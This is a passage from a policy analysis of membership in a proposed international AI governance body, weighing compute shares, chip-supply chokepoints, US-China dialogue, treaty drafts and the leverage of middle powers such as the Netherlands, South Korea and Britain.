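The last row comes from Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which journalists and governments often cite. The tool compares 36 countries using 42 indicators in eight groups, as Parli, Etchemendy and colleagues explain in *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). The groups include research, the economy and infrastructure, but also education, diversity, public opinion and "responsible AI". A panel of experts sets the weights, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024).

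This design is much better suited to judging whether a country has a lively AI sector than to choosing members of a body with power over advanced AI. A country can raise its score by passing AI laws, even though they add nothing to what its companies can build. It can also make up for having no frontier developer by doing well on several lesser indicators.

The index also understates the gaps between the leading countries. The United States scores about twice as high as China but has about seven times as much compute. India's score is more than half of China's, although no Indian company has trained a model above the frontier line. A diplomat who saw only the index might conclude that India was close behind China in frontier AI.

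Rankings below second place are unstable. In the 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's global AI ranking, the United Kingdom was third, India fourth and the United Arab Emirates fifth, according to *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*. A year later, India was third. A body that gave seats to the top three would have replaced the United Kingdom with India after one update, possibly without any change in either country's frontier capabilities. Stanford planned another update by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026).

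### Ten countries ranked three ways

The table below ranks ten countries by compute, by the 2024 edition of the index and by chokepoints. In the chokepoint ranking, countries come first if they have a company that is the only or nearly the only supplier of top lithography machines or AI processors. Countries that host makers of high-bandwidth memory come next, ordered by how many of the three main firms they host.

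| Country | Compute | Composite index | Chokepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 1st | 4th |
| China | 2nd | 2nd | Unranked |
| United Kingdom | Far behind | 3rd | Unranked |
| India | Far behind | 4th | Unranked |
| United Arab Emirates | Far behind | 5th | Unranked |
| Netherlands | Far behind | Below 5th | Joint 1st |
| Taiwan | Far behind | Below 5th | Joint 1st |
| South Korea | Far behind | Below 5th | 3rd |
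| Japan | Far behind | Below 5th | Unranked |
| Germany | Far behind | Below 5th | Unranked |

Only the United States is in the top group on every measure. On compute, the top group has two members. The other eight countries and the rest of the world together hold less than a fifth of the total, so the order of those eight hardly matters. The index adds the United Kingdom, India and the United Arab Emirates to the top group. Ranking countries by chokepoints instead removes those three and China, and adds the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

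The countries in the chokepoint column depend on which steps in the supply chain are counted. Japan and Germany would enter if the rule included essential inputs, such as Japanese chemicals for chipmaking and the German mirrors in ASML's machines. MacAskill must be using a wider definition like this, because he counts both countries as essential to the chip supply chain. Adding rare earth refining, which China dominates, would put China back in the column. Adding the legal reach of export controls would move the United States up. A government proposing to give seats to "chokepoint countries" would have to publish its list of steps, and should expect other governments to argue for adding their own.

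### Companies are not countries

All these figures are grouped by country, but what they measure mostly belongs to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most frontier developers rent the chips they use, Epoch AI notes, so one firm often owns the data centre while another develops the model inside it.

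The usual method assigns each company to the country where it has its headquarters. This makes sense for regulation, where Schwab and colleagues focus on whether a government can act at the point where a developer sets a model's capabilities. The home government is usually best placed to do so. But having a company's headquarters in a country does not give its government use of the company's capabilities. Even American agencies see some new models before release only under the voluntary scheme of June 2026.

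Cross-border ownership makes it harder to credit AI models to countries. Our World in Data assigns a model to the country of its main organisation, while Poleg's chart divides a model's compute equally among the countries the database lists. If the database listed a Google DeepMind model under both the United States and the United Kingdom, Britain would receive half the credit for a model that an American company owns. Neither method is wrong, but Britain would then look like a frontier power under Poleg's method and might not under Our World in Data's.

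Liu and Turobov record where firms are headquartered separately from where the work happens. Swiss companies take part in nine elements of the AI supply chain, but only one of these takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four elements, but its own firms take part in only one. Liu and Turobov stress that neither headquarters nor location alone establishes government control.

The same problem is worse for data centres. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia, fills it with Nvidia chips made in Taiwan and rents it to a Chinese developer. Malaysia can inspect the site or cut off its electricity. The United States can give orders to the owner and block the supply of replacement chips. The Chinese developer gets the trained model, and China has jurisdiction over that developer. Counting by location would credit the whole data centre to Malaysia and counting by ownership would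 credit it to the United States, so neither method would credit any of it to China.

The right measure depends on what the body needs a member to do. To inspect data centres, the body needs the host country's consent, so location is the better measure. For rules on how developers train and test models, the developer's home country matters most. To limit how fast anyone can expand, the body needs the governments that can cut off chips. A state that wants a seat as a data-centre host should be able to show that it can get inspectors in and, if necessary, shut the site down. Its claim would be weaker if its contract gave the foreign owner full control, which matters particularly for the large data centres in the Gulf.

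Physical arrangements can change how much control a country has over AI. Forethought's plan would spread a joint project's data centres across the founding members and give all their leaders access to kill switches. A country such as New Zealand would then have some control over computers in Texas that it didn't own. Nobody has tried this with frontier AI, and the country hosting the computers could presumably try to disable the switches.

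### What the three lists cover

A compute total for a group of countries should use one method of attribution throughout, or the Malaysian data centre could be counted twice. The totals below attribute compute by location where possible. The first column uses Epoch AI's figures for chips since 2022. The second uses the late-2025 split of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. The low end of each range includes only the shares these sources give for countries on the list. The high end adds the most that the other countries on the list could hold. Population shares are sums of UN estimates for 2025.

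| List | Compute, chips since 2022 | Compute, late-2025 split | World population |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's nine founders | 72–90% | 75–85% | 9% |
| Sixteen summit participants | 82–100% | 95–100% | 49% |
| G20 | 82–100% | 95–100% | 79% |

The United States has most of the compute among the nine listed founders. The other eight countries add at most 18 percentage points on the first measure and 10 on the second. Without the United States, the group would have little compute for a "coalition of leading AI countries" and no frontier developer.

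Expanding from nine members to sixteen adds China's compute, but the population share grows more, mainly because China and India together have about 35% of the world's people. Expanding further to the G20 adds little or no compute but raises the population share by 30 points, 18 of which come from African Union members other than South Africa. Without the African Union, the G20 would cover about 61% of the world's population. These figures count everyone whose country or regional union has a seat, however little influence that seat brings.

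A list with high coverage can still leave out an indispensable supplier. Taiwan is on none of the three lists, although almost all advanced AI compute depends on its main chipmaker. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make Chinese participation more likely, but would let it apply to join later. The Netherlands is among the nine and the sixteen but belongs to the G20 only through the European Union. A G20 agreement to restrict chip supplies could therefore cover nearly all the world's AI data centres but still depend on Taiwan's government, which would have no seat.

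## Decide whether the United States and China must both belong

Companies develop frontier models only in the United States and China, so any membership plan has to cover what happens if one of them stays out. Both could belong from the start, the United States could lead a coalition that China may join later, or other countries could begin without either.

### Both countries from the start

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, set out a detailed version of the first option in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute thinks that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to build it safely. Its draft treaty would therefore halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

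The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model and about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

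Rules this strict would apply to universities and small companies in many countries, so the draft seeks as many signatories as possible. But at first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that runs the agreement.

One reason to start with these two is that a halt by either alone would not last. The institute estimates that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The institute expects that the two governments together could bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, where necessary, by imposing sanctions.

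The other reason is that the council can respond to events faster when fewer governments must agree to a change. If researchers found a way to train the same model with half the computing power, the council might need to lower its limits within weeks, and two governments could probably agree on that faster than twenty.

The council could expand "as appropriate and necessary", and the institute anticipates adding states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan fit that description because of their place in the chip supply chain. The draft relies on export controls and on tracking new chips as they leave the factory, so these governments would do much of the enforcement from the first day without having a seat. Taiwan would be the hardest to add, because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and would presumably refuse to share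 a council with its government.

The draft assumes that the two founders will not trust each other, so it supports each in monitoring the other independently as well as through shared inspections. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to monitored chips, and governments would interview researchers and search for hidden data centres. If a smaller state broke the rules, the coalition could impose sanctions and then disrupt its project. If the United States or China broke them, only the other would be strong enough to respond. In practice, the agreement would be an arms-control deal between these two powers that the rest of the world joins.

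### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The institute concedes that the political will for its treaty does not exist, and suggests starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. The two governments took some steps of this kind in 2026, though neither has endorsed the treaty.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Days later, after a second summit in Washington, both sides announced a channel for handling AI incidents and another round of talks in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs,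 but quoted a Chinese analyst who saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the two leaders agreed to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so the name covers more than the vastly superhuman systems that the institute fears. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define what would count as an incident in its announcement. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Washington might expect a warning from Beijing, while Beijing might see the attack as an ordinary crime.

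Before the third summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would also involve sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the two sides had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not limit how capable companies may make AI. The AsiaOne article also shows that the two sides remain far from sharing control. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions to cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, a practice that American rules had generally allowed.

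The leaders also disagreed about regulation. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

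As of early December, the two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. They have not agreed to limit training, admit inspectors or give any third country a role. Around the time of the May summit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the talks could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. Apart from the military commitment, the results are still mostly procedural.

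Some supporters of the talks would keep them that way. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on problems such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They would leave export controls and access to American models off the agenda. They also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, because talks in Geneva in 2024 stalled. The plan is realistic for the next year, but it could not grow into the institute's treaty unless the talks also covered chips, because that treaty depends on counting and inspecting them.

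### A US-led coalition that China may join later

MacAskill's proposed AGI project starts with nine democracies and invites China afterwards. He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept China's inclusion. He also prefers a coalition of democracies because he thinks democracies are more likely than authoritarian governments to reflect, compromise and build in checks on power.

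Under Forethought's plan, China would join on terms that others had written. Members buy shares in the project, and governments' votes depend on the shares they hold. The United States would have 52%, the other founders would have a combined 15%, and all later members could buy up to a combined 23%. The plan reserves the last 10% for countries in good standing. Even if China bought the whole 23%, it would not have the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. It would also need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. China would have little reason to accept these terms while its developers are only months behind.

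Access to the most advanced chips might be the strongest incentive for China to join. But Bessent said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy under American licences, because it was trying to build its own supply. Better chips might be more tempting, since the H200 is a second-tier product, though China would still be relying on suppliers that could cut it off again.

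The plan gives China some protection against arbitrary refusal. Rejecting a willing applicant would count as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders to reject China.

If China stayed out but still wanted the benefits of good standing, it would have to avoid unapproved training runs above the limit and cyberattacks on members. The condition on cyberattacks could cause trouble immediately, because Bessent has already said that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in them. The founders would have to decide whether to hold a government responsible for how others use a model released by a company in its territory.

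Taiwan's exclusion is harder to reconcile with MacAskill's own criteria. He gives founding seats to countries essential to chip production because they have "hard power", and Taiwan meets that test better than any of the four he chose. He omits it to make China more likely to join. The draft treaty lists it among the later invitees as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the Olympics.

The project would still depend on Taiwan. The benefits MacAskill promises the United States include priority for Nvidia at TSMC, which the partners would also persuade to expand production. Under the same promise, non-member suppliers would commit not to sell to countries outside good standing, potentially including China. Taiwan might therefore have to give up Chinese customers under rules it had no part in writing. If China still declined to join, the founders would have excluded their most important supplier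 for nothing. They could reduce that risk by promising Taiwan a founder's rights if China had not joined by a fixed date.

Governments have discussed a much looser US-led group. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders talked about access to advanced AI for "trusted partners", and AI companies called for a US-led coalition. China was not among the five partner countries France invited.

This access would last only as long as the supplier and the American government allowed it, and it would give the partner's government no say over what the company trained next. The companies also have a commercial reason to support a coalition that opens allied markets to them, so their support does not show that they would obey a vote by its members to stop a training run.

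### A coalition that begins without either

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* argues for a joint project without the two leading powers. MacAskill would instead have such a group organise first and then bargain with Washington. Forethought's list of threats the group could make is a good guide to its powers. The table adds one more power, inspections on the members' own territory, and gives each power's main weakness.

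| Source of power | What the coalition could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Withhold lithography machines or other essential equipment from the United States, or threaten to supply China instead | Chips already installed keep running, and the machines contain American parts |
| Market access | Ban AI products whose developers ignore its rules | A developer can give up the market and carry on training |
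| Researchers | Forbid citizens to work on American AI projects | Hard to enforce on people who already live abroad |
| A rival project | Build its own AGI, on the model of the European aircraft maker Airbus | Needs years, and none of the members starts with a frontier developer |
| Data centres at home | Inspect them and limit what they train | More than 80% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China |

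A coalition without the United States or China could enforce rules in its own territory and markets, but it could not stop a training run in either country. Withholding equipment from the United States might slow the growth of American computing power over several years, but at great cost to the coalition's own companies. Its members would also risk American retaliation, and many of them depend on the United States for defence.

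MacAskill accepts that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he expects governments to take greater risks if they believe that AGI is near and that whoever builds it first could leave them powerless. He also argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the coalition would be asking for so little. The United States would keep a majority of the votes and could still decide most questions alone. Such a small request does make a deal more plausible, but the coalition would be using all its bargaining power to win a limited check on American decisions.

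MacAskill suggests that chip-producing countries could threaten to withhold GPUs, the processors used to train AI, but most GPUs depend on Taiwan, which is not in his founding group. Adding Taiwan would make the threat much more serious, but it would also make China less likely to deal with the coalition. Taiwan might also be reluctant to threaten the United States, whose support it most needs against China.

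The best argument for starting without the superpowers is that it would save time later. The members could agree on inspection methods, test them in their own data centres and settle their common demands. If an accident or a sudden advance changed opinion in Washington or Beijing, the members would already have a working system to offer.

### Whether leaving China out would start a race

Critics of a US-led coalition fear that China would treat it as a threat and speed up its own programme. Coalition members might then cut back on safety testing to stay ahead. MacAskill says leaving China out could lead to "racing or conflict", and counts this risk as a disadvantage of his plan compared with a UN-led project.

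Chinese reactions to existing export controls give this fear some support. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators argue further restrictions will only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent's remark about weak demand for H200 chips fits that argument, although he also thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. Chinese leaders would see a coalition that secured the best chips for its members as the same policy, backed by more countries.

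Defenders of the coalition reply that the race has already begun and that a larger lead would make it safer. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. The developers would then have enough of a lead to slow down at the most dangerous moments, when even a pause of a few months might be hugely valuable. Countries that held back would share in the profits, which would give them less reason to race or to steal the model weights. Bessent argues more simply that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

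But others cannot see in advance whether the leader will use its lead to slow down. To China, a project that trains a model ten times larger in order to pause later looks much like one with no plan to pause. MacAskill acknowledges that the larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, and accepts this in exchange for more control over the final stages.

Including China would not end the race by itself. The institute expects each country to suspect the other of hiding chips, and membership would not remove that suspicion. The race argument is therefore much stronger for including China in an agreement that inspectors can verify than for giving it a seat in a body that only holds discussions.

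### Whether letting China in would give away secrets or a veto

The worry about secrets is reasonable, and supporters of a two-state council share it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists leaks through verification and the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks. Inspectors who spend months checking what another country's chips are doing might also learn how its data centres work.

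How much a member could learn depends on the body's task. To enforce a halt, inspectors need to know whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one, but they do not need a copy of the model. The institute hopes that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually let inspectors check this with fewer visits, but engineers still have to develop them. A joint laboratory has more to protect. If technically feasible, MacAskill would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. China, as a later member, would hold no part of the weights.

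Former American officials told Chow (2026), for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that information flows both ways in safety talks, giving Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument is persuasive for talks, where each side chooses what to reveal, but less so for inspections, because the country that is ahead has more to lose from them.

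The objection about a veto is strongest against the two-state council. If each country has one vote, either can block a change and leave the existing rule in force. A ban that lasts until both agree to lift it would therefore survive a dispute about lifting it, but a dispute about tightening it would be more dangerous. The institute cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued and one member blocked any change for two years, a training run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, more than twice what DeepSeek used for R1. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this trend, but a veto could also stop the council from acting on a breach of them.

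MacAskill's plan gives China too few votes to block anything alone, which also gives China less reason to join. A two-state council could instead let each government keep a veto, under a treaty that lowers the training limit every year unless both agree to keep it unchanged. A deadlock would then make the rules stricter.

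## Decide which middle powers get a seat

In this debate, a middle power is a state that cannot match the United States or China in AI but has some leverage through money, chips, talent, energy or diplomacy. Dozens of countries fit that description, but a council that has to act quickly can seat only a few. Some have a claim to a seat because they control something the body needs, and others because the body would represent very little of the world without them.

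### Twenty middle powers compared

Schwab and colleagues had to make a similar choice for their August 2026 study of AI law. They counted a jurisdiction as a middle power if it had no frontier developer but its market, regional influence or regulation affected how companies deploy models built elsewhere. They chose twenty jurisdictions, which were the European Union, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The sample had to cover nine regional groupings, and the choice also depended on which languages the researchers could read.

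They then scored the nineteen countries out of ten on six equally weighted clusters of indicators.

| Cluster | Main ingredients |
|---|---|
| Economic weight | Population, income per head, foreign investment, AI investment and use |
| Defence | Military spending and a ranking of military power |
| Resources and compute | Critical minerals, cloud providers, notable AI models, chip industry |
| Diplomacy | A soft-power ranking and UN Security Council membership |
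| Democracy and AI governance | AI laws and regulators, corruption, readiness for AI |
| Participation in AI governance | Membership of two international AI groups and record at the AI summits |

Scores range from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. Schwab and colleagues use them only to show that their sample covers a wide range of countries. The scores would make a poor admission test because they have no natural break, with no country scoring more than 0.55 points above the next in the ranking. Singapore ranks eighth with 6.19 and Australia ninth with 6.18, so a council with eight seats for middle powers, filled by score, would exclude Australia by 0.01 points.

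### How the weights and the regional rule change the list

Anyone can use the published cluster scores to rerun the ranking with other weights. The table shows the top eight with equal weights, with resources and compute counting for half the total, and with the participation cluster removed. Taiwan lacks separate figures for two clusters, so its average uses only the others.

| Place | Equal weights | Resources and compute count for half | Participation removed |
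|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France | Japan | France |
| 2 | United Kingdom | France | United Kingdom |
| 3 | Japan | South Korea | Japan |
| 4 | South Korea | United Kingdom | South Korea |
| 5 | Germany | Germany | Germany |
| 6 | Canada | India | Taiwan |
| 7 | India | Canada | Canada |
| 8 | Singapore | Taiwan | India |

Seven countries make the top eight every time, which suggests that their place doesn't depend much on the choice of weights. The remaining seat goes to either Singapore or Taiwan. Taiwan is only 13th with equal weights, largely because it scores zero for taking part in international AI governance. Other governments have mostly kept it out, so a body that used this score would exclude Taiwan partly because earlier bodies had.

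The regional rule has a larger effect. If a council filled ten middle-power seats by score alone, it would include no country from Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. If each of the nine regions had to have at least one seat, Brazil (12th) and South Africa (16th) would replace Germany (5th) and Singapore (8th). Germany would lose its place because France would fill the EU seat and South Korea, which scores higher than Germany, would take the one seat left over.

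The study's sample would probably also have been different without the regional rule. Schwab and colleagues did not score Italy, Spain, Saudi Arabia or the Netherlands, some of which might outrank Peru or Kenya. The Netherlands is the most important omission for a power-sharing body because ASML, which makes lithography machines, is Dutch.

### What these governments can require of developers

A country's score is also a poor guide to its legal powers. France and Germany score near the top but have no binding national AI law that imposes duties on general-purpose AI, though EU law applies in both. Brazil ranks 12th and has three binding instruments in force.

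Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions for four kinds of provision: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. Eleven jurisdictions have provisions of all four kinds, but only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none.

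Enforcement is weaker still. Eleven jurisdictions have set up an agency to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds, for example by requiring a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The British, Japanese and Canadian institutes test models when developers agree. A seat would therefore give most of these governments a power they lack at home, and the international body could not rely on them to enforce its decisions until they passed new laws.

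### What a middle power can offer or withhold

The next table lists what middle powers could bring to a negotiation. The last column is a judgement of how well each would work if one country used it to threaten the United States.

| Asset | Main holders | Cost of withholding it | Strength as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip machinery | Netherlands, with Germany and Japan | Lost exports and probable retaliation | Weak alone |
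| Memory chips | South Korea | Loss of major customers, strain on a defence alliance | Moderate for a short time |
| Access to markets | EU, Japan, India | Firms and public services lose good models | Moderate over products, weak over training |
| Researchers | United Kingdom, Canada, India, France | Limits on citizens' freedom to work | Very weak |
| Energy and sites | Canada, Nordic countries | Lost investment | Weak, since developers can build elsewhere |
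| Safety research | United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Singapore | Less knowledge of new models | Very weak |
| Contacts with both superpowers | South Korea, Singapore, India | Little | None, but useful when both want a deal |

Chip machinery should be the strongest of these, and it has come close to a real test. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials about talks between 2022 and 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China an older type of machine. The two governments made an unpublished deal in January 2023, and the Dutch introduced export controls that June but let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

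The interviews suggest that this was not a case of a small country getting its way. The United States and the Netherlands had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch government withdrew licences soon after American officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to less advanced ASML machines. None of the former American officials said that fear of Dutch retaliation had held them back. Their main reason for restraint was that the Biden administration valued its alliances, and several wished they had pushed harder.

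Dylan concludes that a middle power must meet three conditions. It must control something the leading power cannot easily replace, cutting off the supply must hurt the leading power more than the middle power, and the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation. The Netherlands meets the first condition through ASML. It probably fails the other two, because ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its best machines and the company holds an American licence to build them. ASML also spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, so a long stoppage would also hurt the Netherlands' neighbours.

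The case is limited evidence because Washington was asking an ally to restrict sales to China, whereas a Dutch threat over AGI would mean refusing to supply American customers or the Taiwanese factories that serve them. A government that feared for its survival might also accept harm that the Dutch would not accept over sales to China. Still, a council seat is not secure if it depends on the Netherlands being willing to ruin its most important company.

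South Korea is perhaps better placed for a short dispute, because Micron could not quickly replace the country's two memory makers. But threats of this kind become less effective with use. After Japan tightened exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies and their government worked to develop substitutes. ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* similarly cites China's progress towards its own advanced lithography machine as evidence that export controls can speed up self-reliance.

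Restricting market access is a more ordinary threat, and easier to carry out in part. Some analysts cited by Schwab and colleagues expect developers to sell the same model everywhere and only add paperwork for Europe. Others point out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would be expensive. If they are right, the EU can influence models used worldwide as long as developers want European customers. A large buyer can also offer business instead of threatening a ban. Brookings puts purchases by EU public authorities at about €2 trillion a year, and recommends that middle powers commit part of such spending to their own suppliers.

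Counts of AI researchers overstate a country's leverage. The University of Oxford puts mid-sized economies' share of top AI researchers at more than 80%, but that figure includes everyone who "hails" from these countries, even people who moved to California long ago.

Britain's experience shows that influence based on safety research can be fragile. In April 2026 its AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the institute and that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. By September Anthropic had not offered the institute access to its latest model, Mythos 5.1, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Britain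 can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026). Officials suspected that the American government now had a say in who got access. The institute's expertise would be a good reason for others to want Britain on an inspection committee, but Britain cannot use it to force them to offer a seat.

Middle powers can also use diplomatic contacts to bring countries together, but their influence is limited without the major powers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with different powers on different issues and carry ideas between rival camps. The Netherlands and South Korea have led a series of summits on military AI that produced voluntary principles, but JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) says the absence of major powers limits their influence. Britain will take over the G20 presidency from the United States, and Krasodomski's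 *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges it to use the role to seek global guardrails, but says it needs support from Washington and Beijing.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported. Anthropic could not easily sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone until 1 July.

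The order did not exempt allies. Before it, Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). A hospital or bank that had built its defences around the newer models would have had no vote on the decision and no right to appeal it.

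Foreign leaders responded mainly by calling for alternatives. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed overreliance on certain models and said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The EU had launched an initiative on "tech sovereignty" earlier that month, and its commissioner Henna Virkkunen said Europe wanted to avoid risky dependence on one company or country. In France, Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, and the far-right leader Jordan Bardella were both among those calling for AI sovereignty after the order, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council said that the much-discussed American "kill switch" had become real.

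None of these responses was a threat to withhold chips, machines or markets from the United States, which fits Dylan's findings from the Dutch case. Building alternatives is also slow. The order lasted only 19 days, and other American models remained available throughout, so the episode is better evidence of dependence than of serious harm. It also suggests that a promise of access to American models is a weak reward for joining a power-sharing body. A member would want safeguards against Washington cutting off its access, such as a copy of the model running on its own territory or a rule requiring notice and a vote first.

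### Bargaining as a bloc

The argument for forming a bloc first is that separate negotiations let the United States play its partners off against one another. If only the Netherlands restricted sales of its older lithography machines, Japan's Nikon, its only competitor in that market, could pick up the customers. If only South Korea held out for a vote on AGI, the United States could offer the Netherlands better terms for not joining the demand. A bloc that agreed on its demands beforehand would make both less likely. It would also come closer to meeting Dylan's three conditions, because its members would control several parts that are hard to replace and could share the losses from retaliation.

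Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) describes other middle powers as "increasingly realizing the need for cooperation" and argues that Britain should help advance it. Some signs of cooperation appeared before the June order. Canada and Germany signed a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February, and in April the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

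But the same think tank was much more pessimistic in March. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) judged that the political economy of AI made global coordination "close to impossible" and that middle powers were struggling with a widening gap in capacity. It advised governments to prepare for an AI crisis and push for coordination afterwards. The two views are compatible if the October article is about a bloc of middle powers and the March report is about a deal that includes the United States and China. Forming the bloc would then be a way to prepare for the deal.

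In a September 2026 analysis, Brookings recommended that Japan, South Korea and Europe pool money, computing power and industrial data, with Canada, India, Britain, Australia and the Nordic countries able to join later. Members would get access to shared infrastructure in proportion to what they contributed, and major allocations would need a supermajority so that no country could dominate the bloc or block a decision. This would also determine who gets a seat, since countries would earn their places by contributing. It would favour rich countries, however, unless energy, data or markets also counted as contributions, as Brookings suggests they should.

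MacAskill is willing to consider having the bloc threaten to withhold equipment, but Brookings thinks such threats would invite the confrontation that middle powers need to avoid. It would prefer that the bloc remind Washington that each side depends on the other. It still expects the United States to object. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contracts or use security ties to discourage countries from taking part.

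The bloc would start with Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories. Noetra's computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so the bloc would need American permission for its first large purchase. MacAskill's approach would be risky for these countries until they have stocks of chips and an alternative supply, which will take years. In the meantime, Brookings' approach looks more realistic.

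### Why the Netherlands, India and Canada want different things

The Netherlands earns money by selling chipmaking machines, so it wants many customers and few restrictions. It has already lost billions of dollars in sales to China by following American controls, according to Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*. A global limit on new AI chips could cost it more than it would cost any other small state. Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026) advises the country to start from its own interests and niches instead of copying others.

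India imports most of the chips it uses. It would gain from cheaper chips and more suppliers, even if that weakened the Dutch company ASML. ORF Middle East proposes a partnership in which Indian talent, Korean manufacturing, Japanese materials and Emirati capital would help bypass ASML's monopoly. India also has more reason than most countries to avoid committing to either superpower, so it may dislike any bloc that has to choose between them.

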